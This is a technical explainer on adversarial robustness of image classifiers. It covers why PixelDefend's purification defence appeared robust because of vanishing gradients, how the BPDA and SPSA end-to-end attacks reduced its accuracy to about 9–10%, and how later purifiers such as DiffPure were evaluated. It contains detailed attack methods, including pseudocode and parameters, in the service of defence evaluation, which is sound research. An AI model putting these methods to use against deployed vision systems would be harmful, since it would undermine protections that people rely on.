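BIM uses only the sign of the gradient. It moves each colour value by one full level whether the derivative is 1,000 or 10⁻³⁰, and leaves the value alone only if the derivative is exactly zero. A gradient that had shrunk to 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ would still have changed the images. If Song and colleagues ran BIM as they define it, and the steps didn't cancel out, images identical to the originals mean that the computed gradient was exactly zero almost everywhere.

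A shrinking gradient can become exactly zero through underflow, when it is too small for the computer to store. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic this happens somewhat below 10⁻³⁸, which a gradient would reach over 3,072 steps if it were multiplied by about 0.97 per step on average. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic would have been a simple check, since that format can store the result for average factors down to about 0.8. However, underflow along the longest paths would not remove the direct paths from each value to the classifier.

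The substitute for the discrete choice could also have produced the zeros, without any help from depth. One natural substitute is a weighted average of the allowed levels, with most of the weight on the most probable one:

x* = Σ w_z z,

where z runs over the levels in the allowed range and the weights w_z add up to 1. The weights come from the PixelCNN's prediction, which depends only on earlier purified values. The input therefore affects the average only by fixing which levels are allowed. If the software treats that list of levels as a constant, the gradient with respect to the input is exactly zero for every colour value.

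The same average can also be written in terms of the distance d from the input:

x* = x + Σ w_{x+d} d.

Both formulas give the same purified image, but in the second one x appears on its own, so the software finds a direct derivative of 1 even if it treats the weights as constants. That derivative would give BIM a rough but usable direction, whereas the first formula would give it none. There is no evidence that Song and colleagues used either formula, but the example shows that identical images are not enough to establish depth as the cause, and that an attacker may be able to fix the problem by rewriting one line.

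### Three arguments that such images are hard to find

Song and colleagues present the failed attack as one of "three pieces of empirical evidence" that adversarial examples against the combined system are generally hard to find. The other two are that image probability is difficult to optimise with gradients and that the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately.

The paper's results already conflict with this conclusion. With PixelDefend, the ordinary ResNet correctly labels 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 46% of BIM images at a budget of 8. So for at least 39% of the test images, the combined system labels the original correctly and the attacked version incorrectly. Those attacked versions are adversarial examples for the combined system, and BIM found them in ten steps without using the purifier.

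#### Vanishing gradients and cost

A zero gradient stops a gradient attack from searching for adversarial images, but it does not remove them. The experiment would have supported the claim only if an attack had moved through the allowed set and still found none.

The argument about time is that attacking the whole system is very time-consuming. At six minutes per image, attacking the 10,000 test images would take about 1,000 hours on one card, or six weeks. That is inconvenient for a researcher evaluating the full test set, but an attacker may need only one image. Athalye and colleagues argue that it is not meaningful to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. They write that if two defences are equally robust, taking ten times as long to attack does not make one of them more robust.

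Computation time did limit this route. With a budget of 8, BIM took ten steps per image, at 36 seconds per step. At that rate, a search of 1,000 steps would have taken 10 hours per image. This is a good reason to look for a gradient that is faster to compute, but it doesn't suggest that the defence is secure.

#### A rugged likelihood surface

The second argument rests on the experiment in which L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimiser, usually failed to make attacked images more probable. Song and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks should be especially difficult too. But L-BFGS-B was trying to solve the defender's problem, which is to find the most probable image near the input. The attacker's problem is

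max ℓ(f(g(X + Δ)), y) subject to ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε_attack,

where g is the purifier, f the classifier, y the true label and ℓ the classifier's loss. Image probability is not part of this objective. It matters only inside g, and greedy decoding computes g without using gradients. The attacker does not have to solve the purifier's optimisation problem any better than the purifier does, and can treat its output as given.

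The attacker's loss surface may still be rugged, because changing a pixel near the top of an image by one intensity level alters the context for later predictions, and some of those may jump to a different peak of the predicted distribution. This concern is reasonable, but the L-BFGS-B experiment did not measure ruggedness.

#### Separately trained models

The third argument is that the PixelCNN and the classifier have independent parameters. Song and colleagues infer that changes that make an image more probable correlate little with changes that make the classifier err, so an image that fools both models should be harder to find. They count this argument as empirical evidence but report no measurement of the correlation. Independent parameters do not guarantee a low correlation, because both models were trained on the same photographs.

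Even a correlation of zero would not hinder an attacker much. Two uncorrelated directions are at right angles, so a step halfway between them makes 1/√2, or about 71%, as much progress along each as a step of the same length straight along it. An attacker would struggle only if the two directions were opposed, so that every step towards an error made the image less probable.

More importantly, the attacker does not need to fool both models in this sense, because an improbable input still succeeds if the classifier mislabels the purified result. A system that also rejected inputs with low p-values would require the attacker to find a sufficiently probable input, but the argument concerns purification followed by classification, without that check.

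### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Researchers had already seen defences that stopped gradient attacks without removing adversarial examples. They called this effect gradient masking, because the defence leaves an attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that occurs because training produces misleading gradients. They found that seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences claimed to withstand white-box attacks relied on obfuscated gradients.

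They distinguish three types:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect because the defence uses a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random choices at test time, so that a single sample gives a poor estimate.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** often arise when a defence evaluates a network repeatedly and feeds each result into the next evaluation.

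Athalye and colleagues list PixelDefend under vanishing and exploding gradients, which fits the PixelDefend paper's account. The algorithm itself also has shattered gradients because it makes a discrete choice. Its gradients are not stochastic, since greedy decoding always returns the same output for the same input.

They also describe five warning signs, but caution that these may not identify every case. The clearest one for PixelDefend is that an attack with less access does better than one with more. They state this for black-box attacks, which do not use the defended model's gradients, and white-box attacks, which do. BIM on the classifier alone is not a true black-box attack, but it uses strictly less information than an end-to-end attack. It caused errors on at least 39% of the photographs, while the end-to-end attack caused none in 100 attempts. Song and colleagues could have made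 this comparison from their own results, even without knowing the budget of the unrolled attack.

Another sign of a broken attack is that it fails to reach 100% success when the size of the change is unlimited. An attacker with a budget of 255 may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and a purifier that can move each value by only 16 levels cannot restore the cat. Every image should therefore be easy to attack, but BIM with a gradient of zero would still have returned the cat. Repeating the attack at budgets of 2, 8 and 16 would have revealed a related sign, that a larger budget does not increase success.

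Random search is also a useful check on a gradient attack, because it should not find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. At PixelDefend's reported speed of 3.6 images per second, this would take about 7.7 hours for one photograph, less than the unrolled attack took for its 100 images. The published results include a small version of this test, in which a single random change to each photograph, at a budget of 8, lowered the ordinary ResNet's accuracy with PixelDefend from 85% to 83%.

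The remaining sign, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, would not have revealed the problem. If the gradient through the unrolled network was zero, FGSM and BIM would both have returned the original image.

Song and colleagues recognised that their gradients had vanished and reported the failed attempt. They also promised to release their code and invited others to attack the defence. The final version of their paper appeared after the first successful end-to-end attacks but still contains the three arguments.

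## End-to-end attacks that succeeded: BPDA and gradient-free search

Song and colleagues tried an end-to-end attack, but it had no usable gradient through the purification loop. In 2018, two groups attacked the purifier and classifier together without that gradient. Athalye and colleagues replaced it with a rough approximation, while Uesato and colleagues used the system's outputs to estimate how changes to an image affect the result.

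### BPDA: the real purifier forwards, a substitute backwards

A gradient attack runs the system on an image in a forward pass, then works out in a backward pass how each colour value affected the result. Only the backward pass needs derivatives. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues, therefore runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces it with a simple differentiable function only in the backward pass.

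Let g be the purifier and f the classifier's loss. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇f(z) at z = g(x),

where J_g is the Jacobian of the purifier, a table of how each purified value responds to each input value. The second factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, which is easy to compute. All the difficulty is in J_g. However, a purifier should leave an image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1. BPDA uses this derivative in place of the real one:

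∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x).

At each step of the attack on PixelDefend, the attacker purifies the current image with the real algorithm, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, moves the unpurified image in that direction, and clips the result to the attack budget. The attacker never needs to differentiate the PixelCNN.

Athalye and colleagues trace this use of the identity function, a special case of BPDA, to the straight-through estimator, a method for training networks that contain discrete operations. More generally, BPDA can replace any layer with any differentiable function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues note that it can give a more useful gradient even when the network is already differentiable. BPDA therefore gets around the depth of the unrolled loop as well as the discrete choice at each step.

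BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack. It works if the errors roughly cancel over many steps and the image keeps moving toward misclassification.

### A purifier with one number

In a toy example, the "image" is a single number and the purifier rounds it to the nearest multiple of 4, rounding up ties. The classifier is right when the purified number is above 9.5. The clean input is 12 and the attack budget is 3, so the attacker may choose any number from 9 to 15.

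If the classifier's score is the purified number minus 9.5, the score falls as that number falls, so BPDA lowers the input by one at each step.

| Input | Purified number | Score | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 12 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.5 | undefined | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |

An attack that used the true gradient, or one that kept only steps that immediately lowered the score, would stay at 12. BPDA moves to 11 and then 10, neither of which changes the score. It then reaches 9, which the purifier turns into 8, and the classifier errs. The true gradient is undefined at 10, where the rounded value jumps from 8 to 12.

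The attacker has to run the real purifier on the forward pass to know what the classifier receives. Suppose the classifier's boundary is at 10.5 instead of 9.5, and the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. If the attacker uses the identity function on both passes, the attack targets only the bare classifier. It goes from 12 to 11 to 10, where the bare classifier errs, and stops. The purifier in this example then rounds 10 back to 12, which the classifier gets right. With the real purifier on the forward pass, the attacker finds that 10 still becomes 12, takes one more step to 9, and succeeds.

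In an image with thousands of colour values, the direction of each step also matters. The classifier's gradient at the unpurified image can point in a quite different direction from its gradient at the purified image, which is the one the classifier will label.

Athalye and colleagues report that using the substitute on both passes was "completely ineffective" against PixelDefend, but they give no accuracy. The description is surprisingly strong because, if the substitute was the identity function, the experiment attacked the classifier alone, and such attacks had reduced the accuracy of the original ResNet with PixelDefend from 85% to 46%. The different classifier may explain the discrepancy, or Athalye and colleagues may have meant only that the attack was far from breaking the defence.

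### Why the identity works for PixelDefend

g(x) can be close to x even when the two functions have very different derivatives. In the rounding example, they never differ by more than 2, yet the purifier's derivative is 0 almost everywhere. Closeness does guarantee that the purifier's average slope is about 1 over a long enough distance. For example, the rounded number rises by exactly 4 whenever the input rises by 4.

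This guarantee is too weak to be useful for PixelDefend. Purification can change a colour value by up to 16 levels in either direction, while an attacker with a budget of 8 can move the input over a range of only 16 levels. As the input moves across that range, the limit allows the purified value to change by anything from −16 to +48 levels, so its average slope could be anywhere from −1 to 3.

The single-peaked model of purification from the previous section gives a better explanation. BPDA uses a derivative of 1, which is exactly right where the allowed range limits the purified value, but the true derivative is 0 where the most probable level lies within that range.

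These errors do little harm under an L∞ budget. The budget applies to each colour value separately, so a change that has no effect on the output doesn't reduce how far the other values can move. Such a change can even become useful later. Suppose the PixelCNN's most probable level is 90, the defence budget is 16 and the clean value is 100. Purification returns 90 for every input from 74 to 106, so raising the value one level at a time has no effect for the first six steps. An input of 107 then becomes 91, and 108 becomes 92. As in the rounding example, BPDA keeps changing the input while the output stays constant, and its full eight-level change moves the purified value by two levels.

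BPDA also ignores how changing one value alters the PixelCNN's predictions for later values, so its gradient direction is incomplete even where its derivative for the changed value itself is right. The forward pass includes these effects, so the next gradient is still computed at the correct purified image.

Athalye and colleagues describe another remedy for vanishing gradients, which they call reparameterization. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and generates only images that purification leaves unchanged. The attacker can then compute gradients through h and ignore the purifier. This would be difficult with PixelDefend, because greedy decoding leaves an image unchanged only if every value is already the most probable one within 16 levels of itself. If every prediction had a single peak, only one image would meet this condition, whatever photograph the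 attacker started from, and it would be very unlikely to lie within 8 levels of that photograph.

The identity substitute was less effective against Defense-GAN, a purifier that replaces an input with a similar image from a generative network. When Athalye and colleagues used the same approach on it, the attack succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST digits. So only an experiment could show whether BPDA would work on PixelDefend.

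### From 46% to 9%

Athalye and colleagues ran BPDA on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet that labels 95% of clean images correctly without a purifier. At a budget of 0.031 on the 0 to 1 colour scale, or about 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet with PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% claimed in the PixelDefend paper.

The 46% and the 9% come from implementations with different classifiers and purifiers. The original classifier was a 62-layer ResNet with 92% accuracy on clean images. Song and colleagues trained a purifier model that directly outputs 256 separate probabilities for each colour value. Athalye and colleagues used a pretrained PixelCNN++ and converted its mixture of curves into those probabilities.

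The second difference, the use of PixelCNN++ instead of PixelCNN, is probably minor. Greedy decoding needs only a probability for each colour level, which both models provide, and the two score about the same in bits per dimension. The substitution was for convenience, since a trained PixelCNN++ was available. Athalye and colleagues counted PixelDefend among the defences that had no complete public code release when they wrote their paper.

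In slides for their 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues say they reproduced the defences' claims against the original, weaker attacks. A faulty reimplementation is therefore less likely to explain the low accuracy, though they publish no reproduced figure for PixelDefend. They also acknowledge that they may have made mistakes and point to their public code.

Purification itself causes part of the fall from 95% to 9%, because the 95% is for clean, unpurified images. Purification lowered the original ResNet's accuracy on clean images by 7 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues do not report the corresponding loss for their wide ResNet, but even if it were twice as large, the attack would still account for more than 70 points of the fall.

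Sampling error is negligible because Athalye and colleagues used the whole test set of 10,000 images. At 9% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points.

### What the attack costs

Each step of BPDA needs one purification, one run of the classifier and one ordinary gradient of the classifier. Purification takes most of the time. At the 3.6 images per second that Song and colleagues reported, 100 steps on each of the 10,000 test images take

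100 × 10,000 / 3.6 ≈ 278,000 seconds,

or about 77 hours on one graphics card of the original type. One image takes about 28 seconds, although purifying images in large batches may be necessary to reach this speed.

By comparison, the unrolled attack would have needed about 1,000 hours for the full test set, and with a budget of 8 it would have taken only ten steps per image in that time. BPDA can take ten times as many steps in less than a tenth of the time because it doesn't have to backpropagate through the PixelCNN.

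The number of steps BPDA needed is uncertain because Athalye and colleagues give only a range of 100 to 10,000 for all their attacks. At 10,000 steps per image, the full test would take about 320 days on the original card, though researchers could divide the work among many cards and stop early on images that already fool the system. An attacker who needs only one image could run 10,000 steps in about 46 minutes.

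### Adding adversarial training

Song and colleagues had obtained their highest accuracy by combining PixelDefend with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues tested a similar combination end to end, with a classifier trained by Madry and colleagues' method on images from a multi-step gradient attack. This classifier scored 47% without PixelDefend at the same budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend gave "no additional robustness". They report no exact accuracy for the combination, so it is unclear whether PixelDefend had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

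Purification would therefore slow such a classifier down, and probably make it less accurate on clean images, without any measured gain against an attacker who knows about the purifier. The earlier gains seem to have come from testing with attacks that did not account for the purifier.

The 70% in the PixelDefend abstract comes from an FGSM-trained ResNet with adaptive PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues attacked neither component, so their experiment does not directly test that figure. There is little reason to expect the original combination to do better than the one they attacked, because the FGSM-trained ResNet alone scores 0% against the strongest attack at a budget of 8. However, the published results do not show the original combination's accuracy under an end-to-end attack.

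### Obscurity as a measure of what an attack misses

Uesato and colleagues started from the question of how far a reported accuracy might be from the true one. A defence can score well because few adversarial images exist, or because they exist and the chosen attack fails to find them. They call the second effect obscurity and define it as

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f),

where L is the adversarial risk and L̂ is the average loss under a particular attack f. The notation reuses f, which here stands for an attack instead of the classifier's loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, obscurity is the share of images that could be made to fail but that this attack leaves correctly labelled.

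Whether a defence is obscure depends on the attack, so the same defence can be obscure to FGSM but not to a better method. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally efficient attack finds nearly all its adversarial examples. They argue that developers should want transparent models, because otherwise developers cannot tell whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, or find out before deployment whether a system can fail badly.

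The true risk L is unknown, so obscurity cannot be computed exactly, but a second, better attack gives a lower bound on it. If accuracy is 75% under the first attack and 10% under the second, the first attack misses adversarial examples for at least 65% of images.

Uesato and colleagues also suggest asking, before running any experiment, whether an attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. An attack on the classifier alone often would not, because however long it runs, it improves the image for a system without a purifier, and that image may fail once the purifier changes it. Their example is a denoising network that won a competition for defences. It scored 75% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against images computed on the classifier alone, and 0% when they attacked the denoiser and classifier together.

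That result is also relevant to the purification network that Song and colleagues proposed as a faster replacement for Algorithm 1. Such a network would be differentiable, so an attacker could compute gradients through it directly, as Uesato and colleagues did with the denoiser.

### SPSA: measuring slopes without derivatives

Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method that James Spall published in 1992, to attack systems without useful gradients. SPSA runs the system on slightly altered inputs and estimates the gradient from the differences in output.

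The obvious way to do this is to change one colour value at a time, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. SPSA changes all the values at once in random directions:

```
x ← a random starting image within the budget around x₀
repeat up to T times:
    draw n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ with entries +1 or −1
    for each vᵢ:
        d ← J(x + δvᵢ) − J(x − δvᵢ)
        gᵢ ← d / (2δvᵢ), divided entry by entry
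    x ← x − α · (average of all gᵢ)
    clip x to the budget around x₀
```

Here J is the quantity the attack tries to lower, δ is the size of the shift and α is the step size. Uesato and colleagues use the classifier's margin for the true label as J. For PixelDefend, each evaluation of J includes a full purification. In practice they replace the simple step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value.

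The estimate works because the effects of the other values average out. Suppose J is linear with slopes a₁, a₂ and so on. The estimate for the first value from a single random vector is

a₁ + Σ_{j≥2} aⱼ vⱼ / v₁.

Each term in the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum averages zero and the estimate averages a₁. If all 3,072 slopes have size 1, the noise in a single estimate has a standard deviation of √3,071, or about 55. Averaging over 8,192 random vectors reduces this to about 0.61, and each estimated slope then has the right sign about 95% of the time. With 256 vectors, the sign would be right only about 61% of the time.

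The rounding example shows why SPSA can find a slope where the true derivative is zero. At an input of 11 with a shift of 2, the attacker evaluates the system at 13 and 9. The purifier turns these into 12 and 8, so the scores are 2.5 and −1.5, and the estimated slope is

(2.5 − (−1.5)) / (2 × 2) = 1.

BPDA assumes this slope, while SPSA measures it. The shift must be large enough to cross a jump. With a shift of 0.5, the attacker would evaluate 11.5 and 10.5, both of which round to 12, and would estimate a slope of 0.

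For their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a shift of 0.01, a step size of 0.01, a batch size of 8,192 and at most 100 iterations. They do not state the colour scale for the shift and step size, but it seems to be 0 to 1, since steps of 0.01 on a 0 to 255 scale could move a value by only about one level in 100 iterations. On that scale, a shift of 0.01 would be about 2.5 colour levels, enough to change which levels are in the purifier's range. They stopped an attack once the margin fell below −5, well past the point where the classifier errs.

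The large batch makes SPSA a stronger attack. With a budget of 2, SPSA reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 29% with a batch size of 256, to 2% with 2,048 and to 0% with 8,192. A researcher who used the smallest batch might have concluded that 29% of the images were safe. Natural evolution strategies, a related gradient-free method, did about as well at each batch size, and Uesato and colleagues consider the choice between such methods relatively unimportant.

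### From 75% to below 10%

In this experiment, Uesato and colleagues purified images with gradient steps on the model's likelihood instead of Algorithm 1, keeping the usual defence budget of 16. This avoids evaluating the PixelCNN once for every value in the image. L-BFGS-B had usually failed to make attacked images more probable, but gradient descent worked when the model described colours on a continuous scale, using the smooth mixture of PixelCNN++ instead of 256 separate probabilities. This result weakens one of Song and colleagues' arguments for security, since the difficulty of optimising image probability seems to depend partly on how the model represents colours.

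SPSA reduced accuracy to about 10% when applied to the whole system at a budget of 8. This version had scored 75% on FGSM images computed on the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues give the SPSA result as "10%" in their description of the experiment and "<10%" in their summary table.

The starting accuracy may be so much higher than the original 46% because the gradient-based purifier removes FGSM patterns better than greedy decoding does. A different classifier could also explain the gap. In the original tests, a VGG with PixelDefend labelled 62% of FGSM images correctly at this budget, compared with 46% for the ResNet. Uesato and colleagues used a VGG-like network with 94.5% clean accuracy in their initial CIFAR-10 experiments, but they do not say whether they also used it in the PixelDefend experiment.

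Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, even though the sample was small. Uesato and colleagues had the resources to test PixelDefend on only 100 images, against 1,000 for the other defences. An observed accuracy of 75% on 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 83%, which excludes 46%. For an observed 10%, the interval is roughly 6% to 17%, which is consistent with the 9% from BPDA but too wide to show whether SPSA was the stronger or weaker attack.

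The sample was small because the attack requires so much computation. The algorithm evaluates the system twice for each random vector, so a batch of 8,192 vectors requires 16,384 purifications per iteration. At the speed of the original greedy purifier, each iteration would take about 76 minutes, and the full 100 iterations would take more than five days for a single image. Many attacks in the study ended in fewer than ten iterations, and the gradient-based purifier was presumably faster, but BPDA needs only one purification per step.

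Smaller searches can sometimes succeed. SPSA reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to below 5% with 2,048 evaluations per image. If an attack on PixelDefend needed the same number, it would take less than ten minutes per image at the original speed. Uesato and colleagues do not report how many evaluations their attack on PixelDefend needed.

They treat the large amount of computation required as another source of obscurity. A search with more computation might succeed on some of the roughly ten images that survived, so the true robust accuracy could be even lower.

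### Comparing the two attacks

The 46% in the table is the original figure for a different ResNet, whereas Uesato and colleagues measured both of their accuracies themselves.

| | BPDA | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Athalye and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
| Density model | PixelCNN++, converted to 256 probabilities | PixelCNN++ with continuous colours |
| Test images | 10,000 | 100 |
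| Information used | Purified image and classifier's gradient | Classifier's output scores |
| Purifications per step | 1 | 16,384 |
| Accuracy under attack on classifier alone | 46% | 75% |
| Accuracy under end-to-end attack | 9% | Below 10% |

Both attacks prove that adversarial images exist for the systems they tested, whether or not the attacker's gradient was accurate. Anyone with the system can check an image from either attack by confirming that the change is within budget, purifying the image and seeing whether the classifier gets it wrong. BPDA's crude derivative affects only whether the search finds such images and how quickly.

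BPDA requires the classifier's weights, but SPSA requires only submitting images and reading the scores for each label, so keeping the weights secret would not be enough to stop it. A service could make SPSA harder by limiting the number of queries or by returning only the top label, which would hide the margin.

Two groups got similar results with different attacks and different purifiers, so a quirk of one implementation is unlikely to have caused the collapse. In particular, the original PixelDefend's failure is unlikely to depend on greedy decoding, because the gradient-based version also failed.

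These attacks do not reduce every defence's accuracy to near zero, so PixelDefend's low accuracy is not simply what a long enough search would do to any classifier. Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network without a purifier. Its accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under an ordinary gradient attack, and only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. Athalye and colleagues also could not invalidate the claims made for adversarial training.

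These two groups ran end-to-end attacks on PixelDefend only on CIFAR-10, not on Fashion MNIST, where the defence budget is twice as large. Neither group attacked the detector and purifier together. Uesato and colleagues evaded a likelihood detector and broke a purifier in separate experiments, but images that defeat one may not defeat the other.

Nothing suggests that the combination would be hard to attack, though. The attacker could use BPDA for the classifier's loss and the PixelCNN's ordinary gradient for the likelihood, then add the two. In their slides, Athalye and colleagues concede that breaking the parts of a defence separately is not the same as breaking the whole, but reply that combining weak defences rarely helps unless there is an argument that each covers the other's weaknesses. A low p-value threshold could force the attacker to keep images probable, which is the start of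 such an argument, but this would help only if it made the classifier harder to fool. The likelihood attack found images that were probable and still fooled a classifier, although that classifier had no purifier.

### Later use of SPSA, and the response to the attacks

Uesato and colleagues added their attack, SPSA, to CleverHans, a public library of attacks for testing image classifiers. Song and colleagues had tested their code with version 2.0.0 of the library. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016, since revised), Papernot, Faghri and colleagues recommend SPSA for models that are non-differentiable or whose gradients point in unhelpful directions, and PixelDefend fits both descriptions. Later developers of similar purifiers could use the library to run a gradient-free test without writing the attack themselves, although purification would still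 take as much computation.

The PixelDefend group knew about at least one of the attacks. Athalye and colleagues thank Yang Song for discussing the defence with them, and they say in their slides that they showed their results to the researchers whose papers they examined.

Apparently, no one has published a reply that disputes the results or repeats the experiments with the original models. The final version of the PixelDefend paper, from May 2018, cites neither attack. It keeps the 70% figure in its abstract and the argument that such adversarial images are hard to find. The instructions in a copy of the code dated February 2020 do not mention the attacks either. They describe PixelDefend as a defence against "a large range of existing attacks", a narrower claim that the original experiments support if "existing" means the attacks available in 2017.

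## How later likelihood-based purifiers were tested

After the attacks of 2018, researchers kept developing purifiers that move an input towards more probable images, but they changed the model or the search. Many tested their own systems with BPDA or another end-to-end attack. When other researchers attacked the same systems with better gradients, several of the reported accuracies fell by more than 20 percentage points.

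### Keeping the PixelCNN

*Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*, by Bai, Feng and colleagues (2019), keeps PixelDefend's greedy decoding and its defence budget of 16 on CIFAR-10, but visits the pixels along a Hilbert curve, so the context for each prediction comes largely from a compact block of neighbouring pixels. Against PGD images computed on a ResNet-50 alone, the new order improved accuracy from 73% to 75% at an attack budget of 8, and from 56% to 64% at an attack budget of 16.

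Bai and colleagues also tried an end-to-end attack, which they describe as BPDA. Against it, their version of the original PixelDefend scored 15% and the Hilbert version 39%. A vote among eight purifiers, each using a rotated or mirrored curve, scored 52%.

The attack was probably too short to support these figures. It took at most 20 steps of size 0.5, whereas Athalye and colleagues ran theirs for at least 100. On the paper's default colour scale of 0 to 255, 20 such steps in the same direction move a value by only 10 levels. Reaching the edge of a budget of 8 takes 16 of them, which leaves BPDA few steps to correct a wrong direction.

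The number of steps each attack needed also suggests that the search stopped early. For the eight-curve vote the average was 17, counting every surviving image as 20. Since 52% of the images survived, those that failed must have taken about

(17 − 0.52 × 20) / 0.48 ≈ 14 steps.

The attack was therefore still succeeding on additional images late in the search, and a longer search would probably have succeeded on more. It is also unclear exactly which attack Bai and colleagues ran, because elsewhere in the paper they say it estimates hidden gradients by sampling the defence's output.

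The model's scores on clean images also cast doubt on their explanation that the Hilbert order improved purification by capturing the dependencies between pixels better. A model that did so would be expected to assign higher probabilities to clean images, but theirs scored 3.4 bits per dimension, worse than the 2.92 of the raster-order PixelCNN++ they compared it with. Differences in architecture or training may account for this.

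Bai and colleagues also offer a proof that greedy decoding can find the optimal clean image. They assume that images follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution and that the first pixel has exactly its mean value. The most probable value for the second pixel is then its mean, and the same holds for each later pixel. But decoding then returns the mean image for every input. Song and colleagues warned that this failure occurs when the defence budget is too large. The argument also works for any pixel order, so it gives no reason to prefer a Hilbert curve.

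Theagarajan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ShieldNets*, also used a PixelCNN to protect a fixed classifier, as a demonstration of a framework called Probabilistic Adversarial Robustness. They claim resistance to a wide variety of attacks on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to adversarial images that transfer between models. Resistance to transferred images is useful, but PixelDefend also had a good deal of it and still failed against end-to-end attacks.

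### Gradients and noise instead of greedy decoding

Other purifiers replaced the PixelCNN with a model that supplies the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. The score gives the direction in which to change all the colour values at once to make an image more probable. An energy-based model, for example, outputs an energy, which is the negative log-density up to an unknown constant. Taking the gradient removes this constant, so the purifier can run without computing the actual probability.

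Energy-based purifiers typically use Langevin dynamics, which repeats the update

x ← x + η ∇log p(x) + √(2η) z,

where η is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. Unlike greedy decoding, Langevin dynamics moves every value slightly at each step, so later steps can correct earlier ones. The noise also means that the same input gives a different purified image each time.

A score-based model learns the gradient directly, usually by learning to remove noise. If D(y, σ) is the best estimate of a clean image given a copy y with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, Tweedie's formula states that

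D(y, σ) = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the distribution of noisy images. The correction that a denoiser makes is therefore proportional to the score.

Diffusion models apply such a denoiser at many noise levels in turn. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a purifier called DiffPure that first adds noise to the attacked image x_a:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z.

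Here t* sets the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small random steps, and an unmodified classifier labels the result.

The noise that diffusion-based purifiers add can be much larger than the attack. Lee and Kim (2023) varied the noise variance from 0.012 to 0.606 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. If colour values run from −1 to 1, as is common for diffusion models, these are standard deviations of about 14 and 99 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with an attack budget of 8. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise grew, because noise also hides the image content. Unlike PixelDefend, DiffPure has no hard limit on how far it can change a colour value.

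Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never increases the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images, whatever the attack, even one designed with the purifier in mind. The proof does not show that the remaining difference is too small to fool a classifier, because the diffusion time t* has to stay small enough to preserve the picture.

DiffPure's second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t*, so it is smallest at t* = 0, when there is no purification. This explains why too much noise does harm, but it does not guarantee that purification removes any of the attack, so the case for DiffPure rested on experiments.

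### DiffPure and the adjoint method

Nie and colleagues tested their purifier end to end, using the adjoint method to compute gradients through all the denoising steps. Earlier purifiers had often been tested only against black-box attacks or with approximate gradients, because ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every step. The adjoint method instead reconstructs what the gradient calculation needs by solving a second equation backwards in time, so memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes.

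Nie and colleagues combined these gradients with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure achieved robust accuracy of 70.64% and 71.29% with two wide ResNets. They reported a lead of up to 5.44 points over adversarial training, which would have made purification the better defence.

The adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice a numerical solver approximates both the purification and the backward equation, and small errors can make the computed gradient differ from the true one. Nie and colleagues note that the two gradients match only if the solver's error is small.

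Lee and Kim tested whether this mattered. They replaced the long denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same total noise in few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation. The surrogate's gradient is also approximate, but the surrogate is much closer to the real purifier than BPDA's identity function is. They attacked with PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Without averaging, an attack may follow a direction that works against one draw of the noise but not the next.

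This kind of attack left DiffPure with 74.38% accuracy when it used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients. The choice of attack algorithm also mattered, because AutoAttack lowered accuracy only to 63.60% in the same study. More than 20 points of DiffPure's reported accuracy came from how its developers attacked it, which is several times its claimed lead over adversarial training.

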